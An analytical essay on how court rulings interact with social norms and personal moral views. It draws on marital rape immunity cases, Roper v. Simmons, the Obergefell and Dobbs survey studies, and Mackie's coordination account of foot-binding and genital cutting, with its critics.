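The husband took his case to Strasbourg. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing someone for conduct that was not a crime when he did it, and he argued that the judges had changed the law after the event. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected his argument. It held that courts may develop criminal law case by case if the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. It said the series of exceptions since 1949 had made the end of the immunity foreseeable.

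Some members of the European Commission of Human Rights, which had examined *C.R. v. the United Kingdom* first, had reservations about the Lords' decision. Liddy accepted the outcome but called the decision a fundamental change in the law, not a clarification. Loucaides dissented because judges had made previously unpunished conduct a crime when legislation could have done so. Their description of the 1991 decision is more accurate. A lawyer in 1989 could have predicted another exception to the marital rape immunity with some confidence, but the Law Commission expected that abolishing it would require an Act.

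### Whose present-day values?

Lord Keith did not have to prove what society thought, but American judges have tried to in cases on the Eighth Amendment, which forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In *Trop v. Dulles* (1958), about a soldier who had lost his citizenship for wartime desertion, four justices wrote that the amendment draws its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". Later justices turned the phrase into a two-stage test. They first look for objective signs of a national consensus, mainly in state laws and in how often juries impose the penalty, and then apply their own judgment.

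Court rulings can change quickly. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the death penalty for crimes committed at 16 or 17, in *Stanford v. Kentucky*, and on the same day refused to exempt people with intellectual disabilities. It reversed the second decision in 2002. Missouri's supreme court then set aside the death sentence of Christopher Simmons, who had murdered a woman when he was 17, although *Stanford* was still the law. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Missouri decision by five votes to four and ended the juvenile death penalty.

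Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion and Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent used the same facts about the states:

| State law in 2005 | States |
|---|---|
| No death penalty | 12 |
| Death penalty, but not for crimes committed under 18 | 18 |
| Death penalty available for some crimes committed under 18 | 20 |

Kennedy counted the 12 states without the death penalty together with the 18 that had it but exempted juveniles, which made 30 of 50 states, or 60%. Scalia left out the 12, arguing that a state that executes nobody has expressed no opinion on whether the young deserve special treatment. He compared counting such states to polling the Amish about electric cars. By his count, 18 of the 38 death-penalty states, or 47%, exempted juveniles.

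Kennedy and Scalia also disagreed about the trend. Five states had dropped the juvenile death penalty since 1989, four by legislation and one through its courts, and Kennedy stressed that no state had moved the other way. Scalia replied that Missouri and Virginia had since then expressly set their minimum age at 16, and that voters in Arizona and Florida had backed measures exposing juveniles to the penalty.

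Scalia's denominator is the better measure of whether Americans thought youth mattered, while Kennedy's better shows how many states would execute a 17-year-old. Neither shows as much agreement as the court had found in 1977, when only one jurisdiction still allowed the death penalty for the rape of an adult woman. The ruling in *Roper* therefore depended mostly on the second stage. Kennedy reasoned that adolescents are less mature, more open to pressure and less settled in character than adults, so they cannot reliably be classed among the worst offenders. The ruling affected 72 prisoners in 12 states, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*.

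The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide whether to judge a punishment by local standards or by those shared across Europe. Its judgment in *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* recounts that in 1972 a court on the Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency, sentenced a 15-year-old to three strokes of the birch for assaulting an older pupil. In 1978 the European court held that this was degrading punishment. It was not persuaded by the argument that people on the island approved of birching. It called the European Convention on Human Rights "a living instrument" to be read in the light of present-day conditions, and referred to the standards commonly accepted in the penal policy of the member states, in a passage reproduced in the Icelandic Human Rights Centre's *Corporal Punishment*. The island's senior judge then told everyone with power to pass such a sentence that it breached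 the Convention, according to Hansard (1981), the record of debates in Parliament.

From cases like this the Strasbourg court has developed the European consensus test. The court is more likely to require a state to follow an answer that most member states have adopted, and it usually gives governments more freedom to decide when states differ widely. It has never set how many states make a consensus. In 2002 it required Britain to legally recognise a transsexual woman's gender, relying on an international trend and giving less weight to the lack of a common European approach. In 2010 it found that a substantial majority of member states allowed abortion on wider grounds than Ireland did, but it still let Ireland keep its narrower grounds because of the moral views of the Irish people.

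Whether judges find a consensus depends heavily on whom they count. Birching had support among islanders but not among European governments. Scalia and Kennedy also reached different conclusions about consensus when looking at the same 50 states.

### Biased judges and better rules

With this much freedom, judges could write their own prejudices into the law. In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006; final version 2007) use an economic model to argue that the law can still improve on average. They study "distinguishing", in which a judge accepts a precedent but holds that a further fact makes the new case different. English judges treated Hale's rule this way until 1991.

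Their example is a dog that bites a stranger while off its leash. Let *a* be the dog's aggressiveness and *d* the density of people nearby, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Leashing the dog is worthwhile when *a* + *d* is at least 1, so the owner ought to pay in those cases. The first judge hears only about the dog, and makes owners liable when *a* is at least some threshold *A*. That rule wrongly penalises owners of aggressive dogs in places with few people, such as forests, in (1 − *A*)²/2 of all cases. It wrongly excuses owners of gentle dogs in crowded places, such as playgrounds, in *A*²/2 of all cases.

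A later judge must keep *A* but may add density, *d*, setting one density threshold for dogs below *A* and a lower one for dogs above it. Judges dislike both kinds of mistake, but a biased judge dislikes one kind more. Changing the law also takes effort, so only judges who disagree strongly enough with the existing rule will change it.

Suppose the first judge favours victims, and thinks wrongly excusing an owner three times as bad as wrongly penalising one. The best threshold from that point of view is *A* = 1/4. A second judge then adds density, with a bias equally strong in one direction or the other. Their formulas give these results, as shares of all cases:

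| Rule | Owners wrongly penalised | Owners wrongly excused | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge, favouring victims | 28% | 3% | 31% |
| After a second judge who favours victims | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| After a second judge who favours owners | 2% | 18% | 20% |

Mistakes fall by more than a third whether the second judge favours victims or owners, because either judge adds a relevant fact to the rule. The judges' biases also tend to cancel out. If each judge is equally likely to favour either side, each kind of mistake falls on average from about 16% of cases to about 10%. Gennaioli and Shleifer call their general result the Cardozo Theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that "the eccentricities of judges balance one another".

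In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, a single change to a legal rule can still do harm. If society thinks wrongly excusing an owner is three times as bad as wrongly penalising one, the judge who favours owners makes matters worse, even though the total number of mistakes falls. If all the judges share a bias, the rule becomes more precise, but most of the remaining mistakes favour the same side. When judges overrule each other without introducing any new fact, the model predicts that the law will shift back and forth without improving. Gennaioli and Shleifer consider the conditions for fully efficient judge-made law implausibly strict.

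The model also fits moral disputes poorly because it assumes that every combination of facts has a correct answer, and that everyone agrees the facts that matter are whether the dog was fierce and whether there was a crowd. The English exceptions brought new facts into the law, such as orders, agreements and decrees. These made the law more precise about when a wife's consent had ended, but the objection was to the idea that she had given it permanently. More exceptions of that kind would not have protected a wife living at home.

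### What influences judges

Political scientists have mostly studied the US Supreme Court. In the research that Gennaioli and Shleifer summarise, the justices' own views play a large role. Brenner and Stier found in 1996 that justices with extreme views vote against precedent more often than those in the centre. Hansford and Spriggs concluded in 2006 that whether the court follows a precedent depends on how far the precedent is from the justices' preferences.

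Public opinion seems to matter too, though it is harder to say how. Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin found in 2010 that the court decides more cases in a liberal direction when the public mood is liberal. They could not tell whether the justices were responding to the public or whether the same events had moved both. Casillas, Enns and Wohlfarth (2011) found that public opinion still had an influence after they allowed for such shared causes, but the influence was strongest in cases that attracted little attention. This weakens the case that public opinion explains rulings on famous moral questions.

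Neal Devins and Lawrence Baum argue in *The Company They Keep* (2019) that justices care most about the esteem of the elites they belong to, including other lawyers, academics and journalists. *R v R* fits this argument well, since Lord Keith was confident that any reasonable person must share his view, and the Law Commission had found that nearly all legal writers did.

Still, the law sometimes prevents judges from ruling as they would prefer. The two English trial judges who upheld the marital exemption said they wished they could do otherwise, but they were bound by higher courts. The Law Lords and the US Supreme Court justices have no higher domestic court. The justices also choose most of their cases, which tend to be the ones where existing law gives the least guidance. Ordinary judges are therefore probably less free to follow their own opinions than findings about the Supreme Court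 suggest.

### By what right?

Originalists, who hold that a constitution keeps the meaning it had when people adopted it, think judges should not look to current values. In his dissent in *Roper*, Scalia argued that nobody could have thought the Eighth Amendment protected 17-year-olds when the states ratified it in 1791. The law then allowed, in theory, the execution of a child of seven, although it presumed that anyone under 14 was incapable of a serious crime. Scalia added that even if the amendment's meaning does follow society's standards, judges should find those standards rather than supply them.

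Justice John Paul Stevens answered that an amendment frozen at its drafting would not stop a state from executing seven-year-olds today (quoted in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Bans Execution of Juvenile Offenders*). His argument is weaker than it sounds, because legislatures can forbid such executions themselves. By 1988, every death-penalty state that had set a minimum age had set it at 16 or higher. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a better reply, that people who enact a word like "cruel" commit their successors to the principle and not to their own list of examples. On that view, a judge who finds a new punishment cruel is interpreting the old value faithfully.

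Scalia also raised a practical worry, quoting Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. In 1972 the figures might have suggested that Americans had turned against the death penalty altogether. That inference would have been wrong, she wrote, but if the court had made it, legislatures would very likely have been unable to bring the penalty back.

Dworkin's reply leaves open why judges should be the ones to apply the principle, a question the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron pressed in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He imagines a society with a working democracy and courts, where most people take rights seriously but disagree in good faith about what they require. Judges there also disagree, and they settle their disagreements by majority vote. *Roper*, for example, was decided by five votes to four. Waldron asks why judges' votes should count for more than those of elected representatives,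 whom citizens can at least remove. He also does not accept that judges reason better about rights. They spend much of their effort on texts and precedents, whereas the British MPs who debated abortion in 1966 argued about the moral question itself.

One reply is that Waldron's conditions often fail. Legislators have little reason to listen to people who cannot vote, and in almost every American state nobody under 18 can. This reply supports *Roper* better than it would have supported *R v R*, since wives had been voting for decades by then. Richard Fallon offered a different reply in 2008. He argued that if failing to protect a right is usually worse than protecting it too much, both legislatures and courts should have the power to block a law that threatens one. His argument works for executions, but not for disputes where each side claims a right against the other, as people often do over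 abortion.

Waldron objects to courts that can permanently override a legislature, so his objection has much less force against the Law Lords. They abolished the marital rape exemption in 1991 knowing that Parliament could restore it with an ordinary Act.

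## What a ruling tells people about what others approve of

A judgment binds the parties and the lower courts, but anyone who hears about it can draw conclusions from it. Someone who read in 1991 that the Law Lords had abolished the marital rape exemption learned what the law now was, and may also have formed a perceived norm, which is a belief about what others approve of. They may have concluded that most people in Britain no longer thought a wife gave up the right to refuse her husband sex, which is roughly what Lord Keith had claimed.

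### Law as news about other people

The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Laws and Norms*, a working paper from 2011 that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2026, built a model that covers this kind of inference. Benabou and Tirole separate a person's own values from the incentives in the law, and both of these from the esteem or disapproval of other people. Here is a simplified formula with those ingredients, for a picnicker deciding whether to carry litter home:

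*U* = (*v* + *y* − *c*)*a* + *μE*(*v* | *a*)

*U* is how well off the decision leaves the picnicker, and *a* is 1 for carrying the litter home and 0 for dropping it. *v* is the picnicker's own concern for doing right, *y* is the legal incentive (such as avoiding a fine), and *c* is the bother of carrying the litter home. *E*(*v* | *a*) is what onlookers conclude about the picnicker's concern from the choice they see, and *μ* is how much the picnicker minds their opinion.

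The weight of that last term depends on what everyone else does. The stigma is heavy where nearly everyone takes litter home, because onlookers assume that the few who drop it care very little. They can infer almost nothing about someone who drops litter where nearly everyone does.

People seldom know how much others care. If lawmakers know more about the public than individuals do, a law can help people guess. A heavy fine for littering, however, may suggest that hardly anyone would behave well without it, which makes littering less shameful. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that lawmakers should weaken incentives when the law signals how willing people are to do their part, and strengthen them when it signals how much the conduct affects others.

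A ruling on marriage or abortion doesn't fine or reward most people who hear about it, so it affects them mainly as information about what others approve of. How much they should learn from it depends on what they think of the court.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 40% chance that most people approve of a practice, and the court then rules in its favour. A 40% chance means odds of 2 to 3. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply those odds by how many times as likely the ruling is if most people approve than if they don't. If it is four times as likely, the odds become 8 to 3, or about 73%.

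| What the person thinks the court does | Chance of this ruling if most approve | Chance if most do not | Belief afterwards that most approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows public opinion | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| Ignores public opinion | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Tends to rule against public opinion | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The same ruling can raise, lower or leave unchanged people's estimates of how many others approve, depending on how closely they think the court follows public opinion. Political scientists disagree about how closely the US Supreme Court does so, and ordinary citizens may disagree too. Someone who already knows the polls will hardly change their estimate, whatever they believe about the court.

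### The same-sex marriage ruling of 2015

In June 2015, the Supreme Court held in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (Tankard and Paluck, 2017) reports an experiment conducted before the ruling and repeated surveys conducted around the time of the ruling.

In the experiment, participants read an invented opinion from a panel of experts. In one version the experts considered a ruling for same-sex marriage very likely, and in the other they considered it very unlikely, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*. The psychologists recruited more than 1,600 people, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Those who expected a favourable ruling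 thought other Americans were more supportive of same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves. The difference could come from the encouraging text, the discouraging one, or both.

For the second study, Tankard and Paluck questioned a different group of 1,063 people in five waves over the weeks before and after the real decision. After the ruling, participants perceived more support among other Americans, but their own attitudes did not change. Princeton SPIA's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports that this shift in perception occurred regardless of political ideology.

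Personal attitudes changed in the experiment but not in the surveys. Tankard told the Association for Psychological Science that people's opinions are hard to move because they are tied to their other views, such as religious ones. That explains the surveys, but the participants in the experiment presumably had religious views too. Perhaps they answered while the text was still fresh in their minds, or guessed what the psychologists hoped to find. The survey respondents answered the same question five times, but they probably weren't just repeating their first answer to be consistent, because Tankard and Paluck found the same pattern in a separate data set that compared different people.

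Another weakness of the surveys is that everyone in the country was exposed to the ruling. News reports and friends' reactions reached people along with the decision, and any of these could have raised perceived support. The experiment helps address this problem because its participants had only read a forecast.

### The abortion ruling of 2022

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the court ruled against majority public opinion and took away a right. It upheld a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks of pregnancy, and it overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had made abortion a constitutional right. The news website Politico published a leaked draft of the ruling on 2 May 2022, and the court issued it on 24 June.

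The leak surprised nearly everyone, which made it useful to researchers. *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, by Clark, Paluck and colleagues, starts from an April survey of 2,133 Americans. The researchers surveyed the same people again in mid-May and from 27 June, and about three-quarters of the original group took part to the end. Repeating the survey showed how individuals changed. The researchers also surveyed 5,000 new people in May and 5,107 more in June, to help check that the results weren't caused by people dropping out or guessing the study's purpose.

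The April survey asked about the court's legitimacy and about *Roe*. The researchers did not add questions about respondents' own views on abortion, or about what they thought other Americans believed, until May. The results on norms and attitudes therefore cover only the period between the leak and the weeks after the ruling. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Measure | Period | Panel | New samples |
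|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived public support for legal abortion | May to June | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Personal support for legal abortion | May to June | No significant change | +2.6 |
| Belief that the court should overturn *Roe* | April to May | +3.0 | +6.4 |
| Court's legitimacy among Democrats | April to June | −11.3 | −11.4 |
| Court's legitimacy among Republicans | April to June | +7.8 | +7.1 |

After the court ended the right to abortion, Americans thought that slightly *more* of their fellow citizens supported legal abortion. Neither their own moral opposition to abortion nor their estimate of other people's changed significantly.

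The court had more success with legal questions. After the leak, more people thought the court should overturn *Roe*, although Republicans accounted for this change. Clark and colleagues also asked at what week a fetus is "viable, that is, a human life". The average answer fell from just over 15 weeks to just under 15 after the ruling. Because the question treats viability and being a human life as the same thing, it is hard to tell which one people had changed their minds about. The 15-week limit in the Mississippi law may also have given them a number to start from.

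The largest changes by far were in views of the court's legitimacy, which the researchers measured with five questions, such as whether people can usually trust the court to make decisions that are right for the country. Many political scientists had thought that unpopular rulings do little damage to this legitimacy. Divisive rulings on guns and religion in June may have added to the later part of the change, but they cannot explain the fall of 6.5 points among Democrats in the panel between April and May, when the leak was the only major news about the court's decisions.

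### Why perceived norms moved with one ruling and against the other

Perceived norms moved towards the court's position in 2015 and away from it in 2022, but both times they moved towards the view most Americans held. Clark and colleagues think this happened because people inferred the norm from what they heard about how the press and the public reacted to the rulings. In 2015 the ruling and the reaction favoured the same view, so the earlier surveys could not separate their effects.

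The researchers found 21 polls on abortion from around the time of *Dobbs* in 2022. Twenty showed strong support for abortion rights, and news coverage used only those 20. Immediately after the ruling, people posted about 4 million tweets about such polls.

The Bayesian example can account for both results. Suppose someone is 60% sure that most Americans support legal abortion, and thinks this ruling is half as likely if they do as if they don't (these numbers are invented too). The ruling alone should lower that belief to 43%. If the person then sees a set of polls that would be five times as likely if most Americans supported legal abortion, the belief should rise to 79%. The ruling is still evidence against majority support, but the publicity it caused led the person to polls that were stronger evidence for it.

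The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. People who learned of the leak from social media thought public support for abortion was 3 points higher than others did, but their own support was also 11 points higher, so their choice of news source may reflect views they already had. A bigger problem is that the norm questions started late. Perceived support may have dropped in the first days after the leak, when people first learned what the court intended, and the rise in the surveys may be only a partial recovery by the end of June.

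Trust may also matter, because people learn less about what the country as a whole approves of from a court they see as partisan. By May 2022, Democrats' trust in the Supreme Court was falling quickly.

The size of the effect also calls for caution. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, published in Behavioral Scientist just after *Dobbs*, described changes in perceived norms after such decisions as sometimes dramatic, but a change of two points is not dramatic.

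The companion comment on LessWrong describes people "updating" on a ruling as a step towards new social norms. In these two studies, people mainly updated their beliefs about the law, the court and each other. Their own moral views barely changed in the weeks after either decision, although surveys over such a short period would not detect a slower change.

### Foot-binding and the public pledge

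A change in perceived norms can still matter a great deal when people do something mainly because they think others expect it. The political scientist Mackie (1996) argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries for this reason, and that they stopped within a generation when those expectations changed, without a court ruling.

A mother or another woman of the family usually began binding a girl's feet when she was six to eight. She bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, and some girls died of infection. By 1835 between half and four-fifths of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. Families always said they did it because a girl needed bound feet to marry properly, and some parents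 continued the practice even though they thought it useless.

Mackie compares this to choosing which side of the road to drive on, where the best choice depends on what others choose. Mackie and LeJeune (2009), in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices*, later ranked the four possible outcomes for a family considering female genital cutting, which Mackie thinks works the same way. The table below applies their ranking to foot-binding, for two families whose children may marry each other. Outcomes are ranked from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and the first number in each cell is family A's.

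| | Family B leaves feet natural | Family B binds |
|---|---|---|
| **Family A leaves feet natural** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Family A binds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If family B binds its daughter's feet, family A does better by binding too (a payoff of 2 instead of 1), because otherwise A's daughter may not find a husband. If B leaves its daughter's feet natural, A does better by doing the same (4 instead of 3). Both families would prefer that neither bind, but when both do, neither can do better by stopping alone.

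Two families could agree to stop, but this is harder for hundreds of families. Mackie uses a diagram from the economist Thomas Schelling to show how a minority could start the change. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a family has 100 others to marry into, and *x* of them have given up binding. Natural feet are worth *x* to the family, and binding is worth 20 + *x*/2, since bound feet stand out more when fewer girls have them.

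When no family has stopped footbinding, binding a daughter's feet is worth 20 and leaving them natural is worth nothing. If 20 families stop together, they can marry their children to each other and are about as well off as before. But until about 40 families have stopped, each could still gain by quietly binding a daughter's feet. After that, natural feet are the better choice for everyone, and the remaining families stop too.

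The reformers did not need to recruit all 40 families if they could change how families valued the two options. Suppose they persuade everyone that natural feet are healthier, which adds 5 to the value of natural feet and subtracts 8 from the value of binding. The two options now have equal value when 14 families have stopped binding, so the 20 who have already joined are enough to bring over the others.

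Missionaries founded the first society against foot-binding in 1874 for their converts. They borrowed the pledge from the American temperance movement. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Without the second promise, the girls with unbound feet would have had no one to marry. Breaking a public pledge would also have damaged a family's honour. A national society followed in 1895, and a Chinese one, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, which many had not known.

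According to a survey that Mackie cites, the share with bound feet in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, went from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures must refer to successive groups of girls, since plenty of older women still had bound feet.)

Official bans on foot-binding had mixed results. China's Manchu rulers prohibited the practice in 1665, with intimidating penalties, and failed entirely. The republican government banned it in 1912 and succeeded in many places, but leading Chinese opinion had already turned against it by 1908. The signalling model may explain the difference. The Manchus were conquerors who did not bind feet themselves, so a Chinese mother could not infer from their edict what her neighbours would want in a daughter-in-law, as she could from the neighbours' own pledge.

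A small survey in Somalia in 1980, also in Mackie's article, is the clearest evidence that people can be trapped in this way. Of 70 women at university, 60% thought that society should abolish female genital cutting, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. A court or a campaign would have needed to assure these women that other families would stop too, rather than change their values.

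In 1997 the village of Malicounda in Senegal publicly gave up genital cutting, after women there had taken a long course in health and other practical subjects. The following February, representatives of 13 villages with about 8,000 people made a joint declaration. In *Female Genital Cutting*, Mackie treats this as a successful prediction, because the villagers had reinvented the pledge without having heard of the theory. One village refused to decide until it had consulted relatives in ten others, as we would expect if people were worried about whom their children would marry.

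### Did families bind feet in order to match each other?

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that the pledge societies did much to end foot-binding outside the cities and the elite. Almost none of the women in her surveys remembered any campaign against it. She thought girls with bound feet had been useful because they could sit and spin or weave, and that binding declined when cheap factory cloth made this work unprofitable. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced the countryside indirectly, and that her explanation and his were compatible. Both could be true, but if Gates is right about the villages, where most Chinese people lived, the pledges explain much less than Mackie claimed.

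Interviews with elderly women are also evidence against the idea that an unbound girl could not marry. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012), by Gates, Bossen and Brown, covers 7,314 rural women. About 99% of all the women interviewed had married, but only 66% of those married by 1949 had ever had bound feet. In most regions, women with bound feet were no more likely than others to marry into a wealthier household, though in Sichuan they were.

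This damages Mackie's theory less than it seems to. Most of these women grew up while the practice was collapsing, when the theory predicts that girls with natural feet could find husbands. Over a third of the women linked binding to marriage, often with sayings that nobody would want a girl with big feet. A mother who believed this had a reason to bind her daughter's feet whether or not it was true. If the belief was false, though, a misperceived norm kept the practice going more than any real shortage of husbands did, and better information might have ended it without a pledge.

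The most direct challenge comes from *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015), a study of communities in Sudan. If families cut their daughters to match their neighbours, nearly all families in a community should do it, or nearly none. The researchers instead found intermediate rates, with cutting and non-cutting families living next door to each other, according to Quartz's *We don't really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters*. Their evidence included whether girls starting school had henna on their feet, a customary sign of recent cutting. Vogt told the University of Zurich that a public declaration might attract only families already inclined to stop, and have little or no effect on the rest.

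Mackie could answer that what matters is whether families who marry each other agree, and that these families need not be neighbours. This is fair if Sudanese families mostly marry within their own kin, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any mixture of households could then be several groups that each agree internally. Foot-binding fits the coordination account better than cutting in Sudan does, because it was nearly universal in places like Tinghsien and then disappeared there within about 20 years. But it would also have disappeared quickly if factory cloth reached a district over the same two decades, so we can't decide between Mackie and Gates from the speed alone.

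## Whether a ruling changes people's own moral views

Some Chinese parents thought foot-binding useless long before they gave it up, so they could stop without changing their minds about it. Rulings on abortion and same-sex marriage are a better test of whether courts change moral views, because most people who hear about such a ruling never have to act on it and pollsters have asked the public about both subjects for decades.

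Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, distinguish four ways opinion might respond to a ruling or a new law. Their word for acceptance is "legitimacy", because people who accept a ruling may do so out of respect for whoever made it. Their word for no change is "consensus", because the law may only reflect what the public already thinks. Each response would look different in a survey:

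| Response | Average support, compared with the earlier trend | Gap between opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Rises | Stays the same or narrows |
| Backlash | Falls | Can go either way |
| Polarisation | May not change | Widens |
| No change | Continues as before | Continues as before |

Polarisation and no change can both leave the national average flat, so researchers have to follow groups separately to tell them apart.

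### Abortion after Roe v. Wade

*Republican Schoolmaster* (Franklin and Kosaki 1989) compared American opinion on abortion in 1972, the year before *Roe v. Wade*, with opinion in 1973. The surveys asked separately about different reasons for an abortion. Support for legal abortion rose for cases where the mother's life was in danger, the pregnancy resulted from rape, or the child would probably have a birth defect. It did not change significantly for cases where the family was poor, the mother was unmarried, or the parents wanted no more children.

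Franklin and Kosaki call abortions for this second set of reasons "discretionary". Average support for them stayed flat because groups moved in opposite directions. According to Joseph Ura's *Backlash and Legitimation* (2014), Catholics became more opposed to abortion in the year after the decision, while Protestants became more favourable. The ruling therefore increased acceptance of abortion for the first set of reasons but polarised opinion on discretionary abortions.

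Franklin and Kosaki explain this by personal influence. People form their view of a ruling partly by talking to others, so its effect depends on what the people they talk to think. Nearly everyone knew people who thought a woman should be able to end a pregnancy that might kill her. But when it came to discretionary abortions, a devout Catholic and a liberal Protestant probably heard opposite reactions from their friends.

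The comparison has no control group, because *Roe* applied to the whole country. Five states had legalised abortion in 1970, so opinion may already have been changing before the court ruled.

The split between the two kinds of abortion lasted. Chen, Levonyan and Yeh (2025), in *Can policies affect preferences*, give average answers from the General Social Survey for 1973 to 2006:

| Reason for the abortion | Share who would make it illegal |
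|---|---|
| The mother's health is in danger | 10% |
| The pregnancy resulted from rape | 17% |
| The child is likely to have a defect | 19% |
| The woman is single | 55% |
| She does not want more children | 56% |
| Any reason | 60% |

An index of these answers stayed fairly stable after 1978. *Roe* was the law throughout this period, and a generation grew up under it, but most Americans still did not accept that a woman should be able to have an abortion for whatever reason she chose. Support might have fallen without *Roe*, but there is no sign in the figures that the court gradually persuaded the public. Clark and colleagues found that people did not quickly follow the court when it reversed itself in *Dobbs* either.

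### Iowa's voters before and after 2009

In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court unanimously legalised same-sex marriage in *Varnum v. Brien*. The decision was unpopular. Political scientists had interviewed registered voters by telephone just before the ruling and called the same people again just afterwards.

Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert's *Does Policy Adoption Change Opinions on Minority Rights* (2014) found that some of these voters had become more supportive of same-sex marriage. Pacific Standard's *If It's Good Enough for the Supreme Court…* reports that 503 voters were interviewed and that firm social conservatives did not change their views. Those who did were more often Democrats, younger, educated or not religious, or had gay friends or relatives. The ruling seems to have won over people who had opposed same-sex marriage even though most people like them supported it.

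Unreliable survey answers could explain part of this. Some people answer carelessly or have no settled view. A young, secular Democrat who opposed same-sex marriage in the first interview is more likely than most to be such a person, and so to answer differently the second time, whatever the court does. A similar panel in a state without a ruling would have shown how many people switch anyway, but the study covered only Iowa.

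The researchers are careful to write that the new social norms pressured some respondents to modify their "expressed attitudes". Someone who has just learned that the state's highest court unanimously supports same-sex marriage may not want to tell a stranger on the phone that they oppose it. Their answer would then reflect a change in the norms they perceive, not in their own moral view.

### Legalisation across states and countries

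American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers can compare each state before and after its own change. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) makes this comparison using data from about a million people whose locations were known. It measures explicit bias, which people report themselves, and implicit bias, which psychologists usually infer from how fast someone pairs words or pictures. Implicit bias is harder to hide for a respondent who only wants to seem tolerant, so the study partly addresses the worry about Iowa.

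In 12 years of data, Ofosu and colleagues found that both kinds of bias were already falling before legalisation and fell faster afterwards. The decline roughly doubled in speed, according to Courthouse News. Such a change would be hard to see at first. If bias had been falling by one unit a year and then began to fall by two, the difference from the old trend would be less than a tenth of a unit after a month, but five units after five years. This may be one reason Tankard and Paluck found no change in personal attitudes in the weeks around the 2015 national ruling.

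That ruling imposed same-sex marriage on fifteen states that had not legalised it, and bias rose there immediately afterwards. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suggested in a McGill University release (2019) that support in those states had not yet reached the point at which most people would accept a federal decision. He also said that changing attitudes may lead to new laws as well as follow from them.

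That second possibility is the study's main weakness. The first states to legalise were probably those where opinion was changing fastest, and the 15 that never did so themselves were the most resistant. If acceptance of gay people was also speeding up nationally, almost any state would show a faster decline in bias in its later years than in its earlier ones. Comparing states that legalised at different times reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In some of the states that acted for themselves, such as Iowa, judges made the change, so the study compares local with federal decisions more than legislatures with courts.

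*Same-Sex Marriage and Attitudes Toward Sexual Minorities*, an early version of work that Aksoy and colleagues published in 2020, examines the share of adults in European countries who agree that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. That share rose by ten percentage points over the period studied. The researchers estimate that legal same-sex marriage can explain 36% of the increase, or a little under four points, which leaves most of the rise to other causes.

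Attitudes began to diverge from those in other countries only after a country changed its law, which would be surprising if the law were just a late result of changing opinion. The laws had no consistent relationship with views on other matters, such as immigrants, so a general shift towards liberal opinions does not explain the result. A campaign for gay rights could still have caused both the law and some of the later change in attitudes, since campaigners choose when to push for a law and people discuss the issue more while a parliament is deciding.

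Outside Europe, the evidence is less encouraging. *Effects of Same-Sex Legislation on Attitudes toward Homosexuality* uses World Values Survey data from 1989 to 2014 and finds that partnership laws increased support only among people who were already generally supportive. This finding is similar to the Iowa result, but on a much larger scale.

### Looking for backlash

Before 2015, many lawyers and activists worried that a Supreme Court ruling for same-sex marriage would turn the public against gay people. In *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2015) tested for such a backlash, which they defined as a large, lasting shift in opinion against a group or policy in response to an event that threatens the status quo.

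Participants in an online experiment each read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court had legalised gay rights in Oregon, and in another the state legislature had done it. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, about gun control, served as the control. They then said how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians, whether they supported same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them.

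The researchers also tested for backlash using a real event. UCI News' *Political science study co-authored by UCI debunks idea of public opinion backlash* reports that they surveyed more than 2,400 people in early June 2013. On 26 June the Supreme Court issued two decisions favourable to gay rights, one of which struck down part of the federal Defense of Marriage Act. Within days, the team gave the control version of the survey to a new sample. They found no backlash in either test, even among groups who tended to dislike gay people or people whose psychological traits might have made them prone to it.

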